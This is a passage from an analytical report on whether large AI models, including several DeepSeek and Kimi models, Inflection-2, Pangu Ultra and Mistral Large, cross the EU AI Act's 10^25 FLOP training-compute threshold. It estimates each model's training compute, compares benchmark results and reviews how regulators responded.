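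Those 147,000 hours amount to 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP at the full 16-bit speed, or 1.05 × 10^24 at the full 8-bit speed. Adding the larger number to the highest realistic figure for V3 gives 5.4 × 10^24, a little over half the threshold, so R1, like V3, stays below it. The total passes 10^25, reaching 1.04 × 10^25, only if every chip ran at its full 16-bit speed throughout both projects.

Working from chip-hours avoids most of the argument over which parts of reinforcement learning count, because the hours cover both failed and successful attempts, but they probably include too much. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek went back to V3-Base to train R1. If R1-Zero was only an experiment on the way to R1, the guidelines would leave out its 101,000 hours, more than two-thirds of the 147,000 total. That total excludes DeepSeek's earlier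 trials with a 30-billion-parameter model on older chips, which would be exempt as exploratory research.

R1's ability improved far more than this extra compute would suggest. During R1-Zero's training, its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. That training took less than 4% of the GPU hours V3 had needed. A threshold on cumulative training compute is poorly suited to detecting such a change, because training of this kind adds so little to the total.

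### The benchmark results of 2024

DeepSeek compared V3 with the leading models that did not reason at length. The table shows some of the scores, all from 2024. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad for secondary schools, SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems to fix, and SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions.

| Test (score in %, 2024) | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | DeepSeek-V3 |
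|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 73.3 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 75.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 51.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 |
| MATH-500 | 73.8 | 74.6 | 78.3 | 90.2 |
| CNMO 2024 | 6.8 | 10.8 | 13.1 | 43.2 |
| HumanEval-Mul | 77.2 | 80.5 | 81.7 | 82.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 24.5 | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 |
| SimpleQA | 17.1 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 |

V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on 21 of the 22 tests and trailed it by a tenth of a point on the other. It beat GPT-4o on 20 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 16. Its lead was largest in mathematics. Claude was clearly better at fixing software. GPT-4o and Claude also answered more factual questions correctly in English, and DeepSeek attributes this gap to the share of training it devoted to Chinese.

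DeepSeek made these measurements itself, but there is reason to trust the comparison with Llama, because its scores for the 405B model on MMLU-Pro and GPQA match Meta's. Its scores for GPT-4o are between 1 and 4 points below the ones Meta reported, perhaps because the two companies tested different versions. Test questions may also have leaked into V3's training data. DeepSeek removed matching passages, but *DeepSeek-R1* says that this can't catch paraphrases and that tests published before 2024 may be affected. The CNMO result is less likely to be affected by leaked questions, because the contest took place after V3's training data ends. V3 scored more than three times as high on it as any of the other three models.

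Part of V3's advantage in mathematics came from R1. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on answers from an early internal version of R1, and when it tried the same method on an older model, the MATH-500 score rose from 74.6 to 83.2. But V3 was already ahead of Llama before any fine-tuning. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives V3-Base 64.4 on MMLU-Pro and 61.6 on MATH, against 52.8 and 49.0 for the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. The Llama model scored higher on some tests of reading comprehension and common sense.

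### How far "frontier-level" holds

The comparison above leaves out the strongest models of the time. OpenAI had released o1 by December 2024, and V3 trailed o1 on all four tests in the table below, though V3 scored slightly higher on DROP, a reading comprehension test (91.6 against 90.2). R1 closed most of the gap, except on SimpleQA.

| Test (score in %) | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 (December 2024) |
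|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.5 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SimpleQA | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

The scores for o1 are OpenAI's own, because DeepSeek found the model hard to access from mainland China. Under Article 3(64) of the AI Act, the test is whether a model matches "the most advanced models". On these numbers, V3 matched the best models of the previous type but not the most advanced ones. R1 has a much stronger claim, although it matched them only briefly. On 31 January 2025 OpenAI released o3-mini, which at its highest setting beat R1 on science and mathematics tests. Guo and colleagues add that R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators. That would have weakened the case for designating it, because the Commission takes tool use into account.

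Sceptics have also pointed out that the published figures cover only the final training run, as DeepSeek itself states. The 2.788 million GPU hours, and the $5.576 million cost calculated from them at a rental price of $2 an hour, exclude earlier research and experiments. Leaving these out greatly understates what it costs to become a company that can train V3, but it matters little for the AI Act because the Commission does not count exploratory research. The experiments whose size DeepSeek disclosed, which tested 8-bit arithmetic, multi-token prediction and expert selection, were also small, totalling roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP when both runs of each comparison are counted. Undisclosed experiments would have had to use twice the compute of the final run to bring the total to 10^25 FLOP.

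A more serious doubt is where V3's abilities came from. In January 2025 OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. DeepSeek's technical report names only the company's own models as sources of V3's synthetic fine-tuning data. An internal R1 model produced the data for mathematics, code and logic puzzles, and the older DeepSeek-V2.5 produced the data for writing and simple questions. This does not settle whether V3 learned from OpenAI's outputs, because the report gives much less detail about the origin of the 14.8 trillion pre-training tokens, and web text from 2024 very probably contained some output from OpenAI's models, whether or not DeepSeek intended to use it.

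Even if the allegation is true, it would hardly change the FLOP count. The teacher's own training would not count, and although the compute used to generate its outputs probably would, it is too small to matter. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the models in question, but a teacher with 200 billion active parameters would have had to generate about 17 trillion tokens to lift V3 over the threshold, which is more than all of V3's pre-training data.

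However, if V3 gained some of its ability through distillation from models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is only the compute needed to catch up with the frontier, and advancing the frontier may still take far more. A high threshold could still identify the first model with a new ability, but it would miss the copies and close followers, which can do the same harm a few months later.

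*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) names the mixture-of-experts design, reinforcement learning and clever engineering as the key factors in this generation of Chinese models. A model can benefit from both distillation and good engineering, and the public evidence does not show how much each contributed to DeepSeek's results.

### The European response

The AI Office was watching DeepSeek within days of R1's release. *China's DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 29 January that an internal document listed government surveillance, military uses and misuse by malicious actors among the office's concerns. The office also feared that DeepSeek would speed up the global AI race and lead competitors to neglect safety. European start-ups were more optimistic. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek*, the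 French developer Mistral saw R1 as evidence that companies with far less compute could compete.

In the spring of 2025, Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* quoted Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, as saying that DeepSeek had shown "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute", and that large numbers of models had probably passed the threshold already. He said the threshold should therefore change over time, and that the Commission should supplement it with benchmarks and other indicators of capability. He added that the AI Office could designate models based on their capabilities.

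As Out-Law observed, Regnier's two developments call for opposite changes. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models above it, while lowering it would respond to DeepSeek. But a threshold low enough to cover V3 would also cover weaker models that used more compute. Llama 3.1 70B took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the architecture-based estimate. Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba, took about 7.8 × 10^24, based on its 72 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens. Both used roughly twice V3's compute or more, and both scored below it on MMLU-Pro and GPQA.

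The Commission has not taken either course. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an updated threshold but that the Commission had not committed to one. The article also reported that tens of models were likely to pass the current threshold in the coming months.

Out-Law thought it highly likely that the Commission would at least consider designating DeepSeek's models, whether or not they met the threshold. The criteria for designation in Annex XIII include the number of registered users, and DeepSeek's app had become hugely popular. They also include the number of parameters, so V3's total of 671 billion would be relevant here, although it is the wrong input for a FLOP count. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that users can trick R1 into producing dangerous content, such as plans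 for making explosives, and that its better reasoning makes such plans more workable. They rate the model's built-in safety as moderate, comparable with GPT-4o's, and warn that others can fine-tune the public weights to weaken its protections.

The Commission does not appear to have announced that it has designated any DeepSeek model. Timing is a plausible reason. The case that R1 matched the most advanced models was strongest in January 2025, but the rules on general-purpose models did not apply until 2 August that year, and the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Because the law compares a model with the best of its time, the case for designating R1 weakened as competitors released new models. DeepSeek's later, larger models are now the more obvious candidates.

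Without a designation, V3 and R1 fall under the ordinary rules for general-purpose models, without the stricter tier's duties. Because both came out before August 2025, DeepSeek has until August 2027 to comply. If its licences qualify as open-source, it also keeps the exemptions from documentation requirements that Meta cannot use for Llama 3.1 405B.

The most visible restriction on DeepSeek in the EU came under data-protection law, when Italy's regulator blocked the company's app in January 2025. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) found the ban still in force a year on. It describes DeepSeek as quick to cooperate in South Korea, where the privacy regulator is known for tough enforcement, and more reluctant in Europe. If a DeepSeek model were designated, the Commission would have to enforce the resulting duties against a company with that record, based outside the EU, whose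 model weights are already public.

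## DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2 and other large open-weight models since V3

In the twenty months after V3's release, several developers published large open-weight models that, like V3, had an estimated training compute below 10^25 FLOP. The best of them performed about as well as the leading closed models had months earlier. DeepSeek's successor to V3, V4-Pro, is so close to the threshold that whether it falls above or below depends on which operations one counts.

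All the models in the table are mixture-of-experts models, so the compute estimate is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. *Thomson* (2026) applies the Commission's methods to its developers' own mixture-of-experts models and also uses active parameters. The last column gives the number of training tokens each model would need to reach 10^25 FLOP.

| Model (developer, release) | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimate (FLOP) | Tokens to reach 10^25 |
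|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba, 2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 76 trillion |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 52 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI, early 2026) | 32 billion | about 30.5 trillion, including K2's | 5.9 × 10^24 | 52 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (April 2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 128 trillion |
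| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 34 trillion |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, July 2026) | 104 billion | not announced at launch | unknown | 16 trillion |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom, August 2026) | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 51 trillion |

Most of the inputs come from the developers' own reports. *Kimi K2* (2025) and the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) cover the two earlier Kimi models, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) covers the Korean model, which is unrelated to Kimi K2 despite its name. The token count for Qwen3 is second-hand, from *Limite 1B* (2026), a report that compares the compute of a small model with that of others. Published FLOP figures need care because they can cover different training stages. The comparison in *Limite 1B* leaves out reinforcement learning for its own model, and for the others it includes whichever stages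 their developers described.

A model can approach the threshold through updates, as Kimi K2.5 has. Moonshot built it by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens, nearly as many as in K2's original training. The compute used to train K2 also counts, so K2.5's total is almost twice K2's. Training the same model on another 22 trillion tokens would take it past 10^25 FLOP.

Below the threshold, compute is a poor guide to ability. Qwen3-235B and K2.5 differ by only about a fifth in estimated compute. But K2.5 beat the Instruct version of Qwen3-235B on all nine tests of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), in one case by 70.3 to 15.7.

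### DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 3% below the threshold

DeepSeek released a preview of V4-Pro on 24 April 2026 and the official version on 13 August, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chips and AI. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the model 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token, and 33 trillion training tokens. The architecture-based estimate is

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.70 × 10^24 FLOP.

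Both inputs are rounded, but rounding alone can't move the model across the threshold, because the true product lies between 9.46 and 9.95 × 10^24 FLOP. The shortfall is 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP, the compute needed to pre-train on one trillion more tokens.

Attention, the comparisons between tokens that the short formula omits, matters much more for V4-Pro than it did for V3. V4-Pro reduces this work by merging every 4 or every 128 older tokens into a single entry, but all 61 layers still compare each token with the 128 uncompressed tokens before it. Based on the published layer sizes, those comparisons add about 2 billion operations to a forward pass of 98 billion, or 2%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a different model, also estimates the omitted attention work at about 2% of the total.

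V4-Pro also has the same kind of multi-token prediction module as V3, and it adds roughly 1.8 billion active parameters during training. The figure of 49 billion active parameters appears to exclude these, because the main model's layers already add up to about 49 billion.

| Operations counted in V4-Pro's pre-training | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 9.7 × 10^24 |
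| Plus comparisons with the 128 preceding tokens | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| Plus multi-token prediction as well | 1.03 × 10^25 |
| The same, less 0.9 billion parameters that need no multiplication | 1.01 × 10^25 |

The last row adjusts for the table that converts each token into numbers. The model only looks values up in this table, so its parameters require almost no computation, but DeepSeek may have included them in the 49 billion. Comparisons with the compressed older text would raise the total again, by about 4% for documents of 4,000 tokens, the sequence length at the start of training. These rough calculations suggest that V4-Pro's pre-training alone slightly exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

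DeepSeek could still defend the lower figure, because the Commission offers the short formula and allows a 30% margin, which for a reported 9.7 × 10^24 runs from 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25. But DeepSeek's engineers published a fuller count for V3 that includes attention, so the company would find it awkward to call the short formula its best estimate for a model this close to the threshold.

The hardware-based method is too coarse to decide the matter. The Beam model's developers achieved 21% utilisation in steady pre-training, or 18% with restarts included. The totals in *Thomson* imply about 65%. Even an outsider who knew exactly which chips DeepSeek used, and for how long, could misestimate the training compute by a factor of three by choosing the wrong utilisation from that range.

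### How much post-training would carry V4-Pro over

Even if the Commission accepted 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, that figure would leave out the extensive training DeepSeek did afterwards. DeepSeek used fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning to turn the base model into more than ten specialist models, for fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work. It then combined their abilities in one final model by on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own answers, the relevant specialist calculates the probability of every possible next token, and training moves the final model's probabilities towards the specialist's.

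The amount of such work needed to fill the gap depends on how many passes each token requires. The table assumes that the specialists are the same size as the final model.

| Work added after pre-training | Operations per token | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 294 billion | 1.0 trillion |
| Reinforcement learning: write the answer, then train on it | 392 billion | 760 billion |
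| On-policy distillation: write, run the specialist, then train | 490 billion | 610 billion |
| Writing private synthetic data | 98 billion | 3.0 trillion |

All of these amounts are plausible. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open models unrelated to Kimi, describes a pre-training mix with about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. If the 147,000 chip-hours DeepSeek used for R1 ran at the speed it achieved in V3's pre-training, they amounted to 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP. V4-Pro has a third more active parameters than R1, so the same number of tokens would take 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, nine-tenths of the gap. Training ten specialists, some of them on texts of up to a million tokens, very probably took more than that.

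It is less clear whether the specialists' training counts. The guidelines exclude the training of a parent model used in distillation, but they include the earlier training of weights that a developer merges into the model. DeepSeek describes its method as merging the specialists' abilities, but it does this by training on their outputs rather than combining their weights, so the method fits the wording of the distillation exemption better. The compute for the distillation itself should count either way.

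The exemption for separate reward models probably doesn't help DeepSeek. For tasks that a program can't check, DeepSeek used V4-Pro itself as the judge and trained its judging and its answers together, so training the judge also trained the model whose compute is being counted.

DeepSeek also had to roll back parts of the pre-training run when the error suddenly jumped. Even if the abandoned steps count, filling the gap would take about 10,700 of them at the largest batch size, which seems unlikely because *DeepSeek-V4* describes the rollbacks as short.

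V4-Pro came out after 2 August 2025, so it doesn't have until 2027 to comply, as V3, R1 and Llama 3.1 405B do. If its total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP and DeepSeek supplies it in the EU, DeepSeek had to notify the Commission and meet the stricter duties from the start. If the total is lower, another company could take V4-Pro past 10^25 FLOP with about 3% more compute, and nobody would have to notify the Commission, because the addition would be too small to trigger the one-third rule.

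### Kimi K3 is probably above

Moonshot AI, based in Beijing, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights ten days later, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), says the model has 2.8 trillion parameters but does not give the number of training tokens. Neither does *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a detailed outside summary. The model card for *Kimi K3* lists 104 billion active parameters, over three times K2's figure and twice V4-Pro's.

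If K3 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, as K2 was, its training compute would be 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, almost the same as V4-Pro's. If it was trained on 33 trillion, as V4-Pro was, the figure would be 2.1 × 10^25. The larger figure is closer to current practice. To stay below the threshold, K3 would need fewer than about 154 training tokens per active parameter, while the other models in the first table range from 258 for A.X K2 to almost 2,500 for V4-Flash. Llama 3.1 405B had a much lower ratio, 39, but it was a dense model from 2024.

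K3 also went through heavy post-training. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes nine specialist teachers, covering three fields at three levels of reasoning effort, which Moonshot distilled into one model. Even if pre-training used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, post-training could have brought the total up to the threshold.

K3 is therefore weak evidence that the threshold misses frontier models. If the estimate is right, the law already presumes that K3 carries systemic risk, and the only difficulty is that outsiders can't confirm the estimate.

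### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI measures the gap between open-weight and closed models with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. On 29 May 2026 it estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 index points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

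Other estimates fall in a similar range. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) measured how long before each open model's release a closed model had first reached the same score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In June, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60. The lag in months can stay short even while the gap in scores between an open model and the best closed model grows.

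The average lag also hides differences between skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly on which open-weight models were about seven months behind. Developers can also tune their models to well-known public tests, which would make the lag look shorter than it is on unfamiliar work.

K3 was released after these measurements. In *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, Shen reports a view that K3 cut China's lag behind the United States to "a matter of weeks". Moonshot itself was more modest, saying K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The table gives some of K3's results. DeepSWE and SWE Marathon test software engineering, and Terminal Bench tests command-line work.

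| Test (score in %) | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 | 46.2 |
| SWE Marathon | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 | 13.0 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 84.6 | 82.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.0 | 91.2 |

Moonshot assembled these scores from several sources, and the models often ran in different software, so differences of a few points mean little. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites two independent tests by Artificial Analysis with similar results. K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in one and second to Claude Fable 5 in the other, which tests office work. Results also depend on the test. GLM-5.2 was within three points of the leader on the science questions of GPQA Diamond but 27 points behind on DeepSWE.

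These lag estimates compare open models with closed ones, whereas the AI Act's threshold separates models by training compute. Llama 3.1 405B was open and above the threshold, and K3 probably is too, so the best model below the threshold may lag by more than the average open model. DeepSeek's assessment of V4-Pro is more relevant. The company found that its model beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tests, fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and trailed the frontier by about three to six months. On agent tasks, it was level with the best open models of the time and slightly worse than the best closed ones.

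### What a lag of a few months means for the threshold

DeepSeek says V4-Pro did not match the most advanced models when it was released. Under the Act's definition, that keeps it out of the stricter tier unless its compute brings it in. A defender of the threshold can reasonably argue that the leading models are still those with the most compute, and that models below the threshold follow them.

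That defence works only if the danger comes from being first. As with V3, close followers can do the same harm a few months later, and open weights make that harm harder to prevent. The provider of a closed model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but nobody can do this to people running a downloaded model. A sub-threshold open model may therefore be the first model with a given ability to be available without these controls, even though it is months behind the leading models on every index. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say they think GLM 5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth, but do not think R1 could.

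General capability indexes can't measure how dangerous these models are, because an average lag of four months behind closed models could be one month in hacking or a year in biology. They do show that the average lag is short. If a closed model above the threshold gains a dangerous ability and an open model below it follows within half a year, the stricter tier has mostly just delayed the ability's spread.

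V4-Flash is a harder case for the threshold's defenders than V4-Pro. It was trained with a quarter of 10^25 FLOP, yet when given more tokens to think before answering, it performed about as well as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning. DeepSeek's tests of its base models, before any post-training, suggest what V4-Pro gained from its extra compute.

| Test of base models (score in %) | V4-Flash (2.5 × 10^24 FLOP) | V4-Pro (9.7 × 10^24 FLOP) |
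|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (facts) | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| FACTS Parametric (facts) | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| MATH | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| CMath (Chinese school mathematics) | 93.6 | 90.9 |

V4-Pro used almost four times the training compute of V4-Flash and scored nearly twice as high on factual recall, but its lead in mathematics was much smaller. Some of this difference comes from V4-Pro's larger number of parameters rather than from compute. Even so, a threshold on training compute seems to track factual recall more closely than reasoning. V4-Flash also trailed V4-Pro on the most difficult agent tasks, so it is not a full substitute.

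### Why the same ability takes less compute

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Part of it comes from model design. K3 uses only 16 of its 896 specialised experts for each token, and three-quarters of its attention layers use a method whose compute grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than with the square of the length as in standard attention. Moonshot says such changes, together with better training methods and data, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into performance.

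Better data also contributes. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on 8.5 trillion tokens, compared with about 10 trillion for its predecessor, yet the new model scored more than 30 percentage points higher on some benchmarks. The company credits an improved process for selecting and cleaning the text. K2-Horizon's developers used large amounts of synthetic text. Their flagship model, which has 23 billion active parameters, ranked first or second on most agent and coding tests against four other open models, most of them larger.

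How fast the saving grows depends heavily on which models one compares. K2 and K3 appeared a year apart, so Moonshot's figure implies that the compute needed for a given result halves about every nine months. DeepSeek's results suggest both slower and faster rates. Sixteen months after V3's release, V4-Flash beat V3.2 on most base-model tests with about three-quarters of the compute used to train V3. That is a saving of at least 1.3 times, since V4-Flash was also the better model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that by September 2026, less than five months after V4-Pro's preview, DeepSeek had a base model with 8 or 16 billion active parameters that performed on a par with V4-Pro, which has 49 billion. If both were trained on the same number of tokens, the saving was between three and six times.

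These are developers' claims about their own models, on tests they chose, and a comparison of only two models is weak evidence for an annual rate. Some of the saving may also come from following other companies, since a follower can learn from their papers and outputs and skip experiments that failed elsewhere. Epoch AI looked for signs of this in the accounts that Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, published before their stock-market listings. Followers should need fewer experiments and so use a larger share of their research compute on final training runs. MiniMax's share fitted that expectation, but Z.ai's did not. Final runs took less than half of the research compute at both companies and at the third company in the comparison.

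Developers can put efficiency gains toward larger models instead of smaller training runs. Moonshot combined its more efficient design with three times as many active parameters, so K3 probably passed 10^25 FLOP. But if efficiency keeps improving at Moonshot's rate, a developer content to match V4-Pro could do so in the spring of 2027 with about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, only a little more than DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024.

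## Inflection-2, Pangu Ultra and Mistral Large: figures too close or too uncertain to settle

Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5 and Huawei's Pangu Ultra, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are models for which a few percent of training compute could decide the classification. All three have published or estimated totals within about 20% of 10^25 FLOP. For each, the developer disclosed a rounded compute total, a comparison with a competitor, or the numbers of parameters and tokens. The French company Mistral AI discloses much less about its large models, so outsiders have to estimate training compute from costs, chips and benchmark scores.

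### Inflection-2 and "greater than"

Inflection AI, the American start-up behind the chatbot Pi, announced on 22 November 2023 that it had finished training Inflection-2. The company's *Inflection-2* (2023) gives the training compute as "~10²⁵ FLOPs", on 5,000 H100 chips.

The AI Act's presumption applies only to models trained with "greater than" 10^25 FLOP, so it would not cover a model at exactly that figure, but summaries of the law are often unclear on this point. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in a German trade magazine, describes the stricter tier as covering models that reach or exceed the threshold, which would include Inflection-2.

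The rounding probably matters more than the wording. Any total between 9.5 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 rounds to 10^25 at one significant figure, and most of that range is above the threshold. Even a formal notice might not settle the question, because the Commission asks for two significant figures and 9.96 × 10^24 would be reported as 1.0 × 10^25.

The announcement also describes Inflection-2 before the further training that Inflection AI planned to do before releasing it on Pi. Fine-tuning counts towards the total, so the model stays below the threshold only if pre-training used somewhat less than the round figure of 10^25 FLOP.

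An outsider can't work out from the hardware whether Inflection-2 crossed the threshold, because Inflection AI did not say how long the training run took. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 5,000 H100s perform 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP a day and reach 10^25 in about 58 days. Each further day adds nearly 2% to that total, so an outsider would need to know the length of the run almost to the day, and the utilisation just as precisely.

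### Inflection-2.5 and the compute of GPT-4

The company released its next model on 7 March 2024. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024) reports that the model achieved more than 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of the training compute, but gives no figure in FLOP. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's compute, and the software developer Willison (2024) remarked on 8 March that he hadn't known it was public knowledge. Epoch AI estimates it at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and 40% of that is 8.4 × 10^24, below the threshold.

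Epoch AI lists Inflection-2.5 at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. It assumes that Inflection-2.5 took at least as much compute as Inflection-2 because Inflection-2.5 scored higher on a range of benchmarks. This is a weak reason on its own, since developers often get better results from less compute.

A stronger reason would be that Inflection-2.5 was built from Inflection-2. Inflection AI calls it an "upgraded in-house model", which could mean that the company trained the existing model further. The earlier compute would then count, so the total would be at least as high as Inflection-2's. If the company instead did a new pre-training run, 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP could be right. The announcement is compatible with both possibilities.

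The two figures would also agree if GPT-4 used 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, since 40% of that is exactly 10^25. That total for GPT-4 is only 19% above Epoch AI's estimate, which Epoch AI rates as low-precision. Inflection AI knew how much compute it had used, but an outsider can't classify Inflection-2.5 from the announcement without knowing GPT-4's training compute to within a fifth.

### Pangu Ultra, 7% above

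Huawei's Pangu team describes its model in *Pangu Ultra* (2025). It is a dense language model with 135 billion parameters, which Huawei trained on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 of its own Ascend chips. The architecture-based estimate is

6 × (1.35 × 10^11) × (1.32 × 10^13) = 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP.

Pangu Ultra's estimated training compute stays above the threshold even after allowing for rounding in the inputs, which could lower it only to 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP. It also stays above if we leave out the table that converts tokens into numbers, as with V4-Pro. The table has 12,288 numbers for each of 153,376 possible tokens, or 1.9 billion parameters, and the total without it is 1.05 × 10^25. Huawei's own comparison also gives a figure above the threshold, putting the model's training compute at about 29% of Llama 3.1 405B's, or 1.1 × 10^25.

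Everything the short formula omits would raise the total. Comparisons between tokens add 3% to 7% for texts of 4,096 tokens, depending on whether comparisons with later tokens are counted. Huawei then fine-tuned the model and applied reinforcement learning, without saying how much compute either took. Huawei also used large amounts of synthetic text in pre-training, and if that text was private, the compute used to generate it counts too.

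Pangu Ultra crossed the threshold late in its training. Huawei began with 12 trillion tokens of general text, which took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The total passed 10^25 FLOP a little under halfway through the next 0.8 trillion tokens, which were mostly mathematics and code. A provider planning only the first phase would have had no reason to notify the Commission, but one planning all the phases could have calculated in advance that the model would exceed the threshold.

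Pangu Ultra also performs similarly to a model below the threshold, DeepSeek-R1. In Huawei's tests, the two were within 1.1 points of each other on five of six benchmarks, and Pangu Ultra led by 74.2 to 71.5 on the sixth, the science test GPQA Diamond. Training R1 took at most about half as much compute. If both models were on the EU market, the presumption would apply only to Pangu Ultra.

It is unclear whether Huawei has any obligations to the Commission. The company said it would make Pangu Ultra available to its commercial customers, but the Act's duties apply only if it supplies the model in the EU.

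### Applying the 30% margin

Applied to these models and to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, the margin of error that the Commission allows gives the following ranges.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Range within 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 7.0 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Inflection-2.5, from GPT-4's estimated compute | 8.4 × 10^24 | 5.9 × 10^24 to 1.09 × 10^25 |
| Inflection-2.5, as Epoch AI lists it | 1.0 × 10^25 | 7.0 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 |
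| Pangu Ultra | 1.07 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^24 to 1.39 × 10^25 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^24 to 1.03 × 10^25 |

Every range includes the threshold, but the best estimate decides, which puts Pangu Ultra above it and Qwen2.5-72B below.

The 30% margin is also wider than some of these cases require. Huawei and Alibaba know their parameter and token counts exactly, so their main uncertainty is what to include, such as synthetic data and post-training. An outsider who knows neither number usually needs a margin wider than 30%.

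### Mistral Large and Large 2: estimates from money and chips

Epoch AI puts Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, using the known cost of training the model and the price charged by Scaleway, a company that rents out chips. The method is a hardware-based estimate in which money takes the place of a chip count:

C = (training cost ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × H × U.

Suppose a developer spent €20 million on H100s at €2 per chip-hour (these are round numbers, not Epoch AI's). That would buy 10 million chip-hours. At 31% utilisation, the chips would perform 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but at 28% the total would fall just below the threshold. A price about a tenth higher would lower the total by nearly as much.

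Both the cost and the price are uncertain. A large customer may pay less than the advertised price, which would make the true compute higher than estimated. A company may also include failed runs, smaller models or salaries in its training cost, which would make it lower. The estimate is only 10% above the threshold, so errors of this kind leave it unclear whether the model crossed it, and Epoch AI rates the estimate as low-precision.

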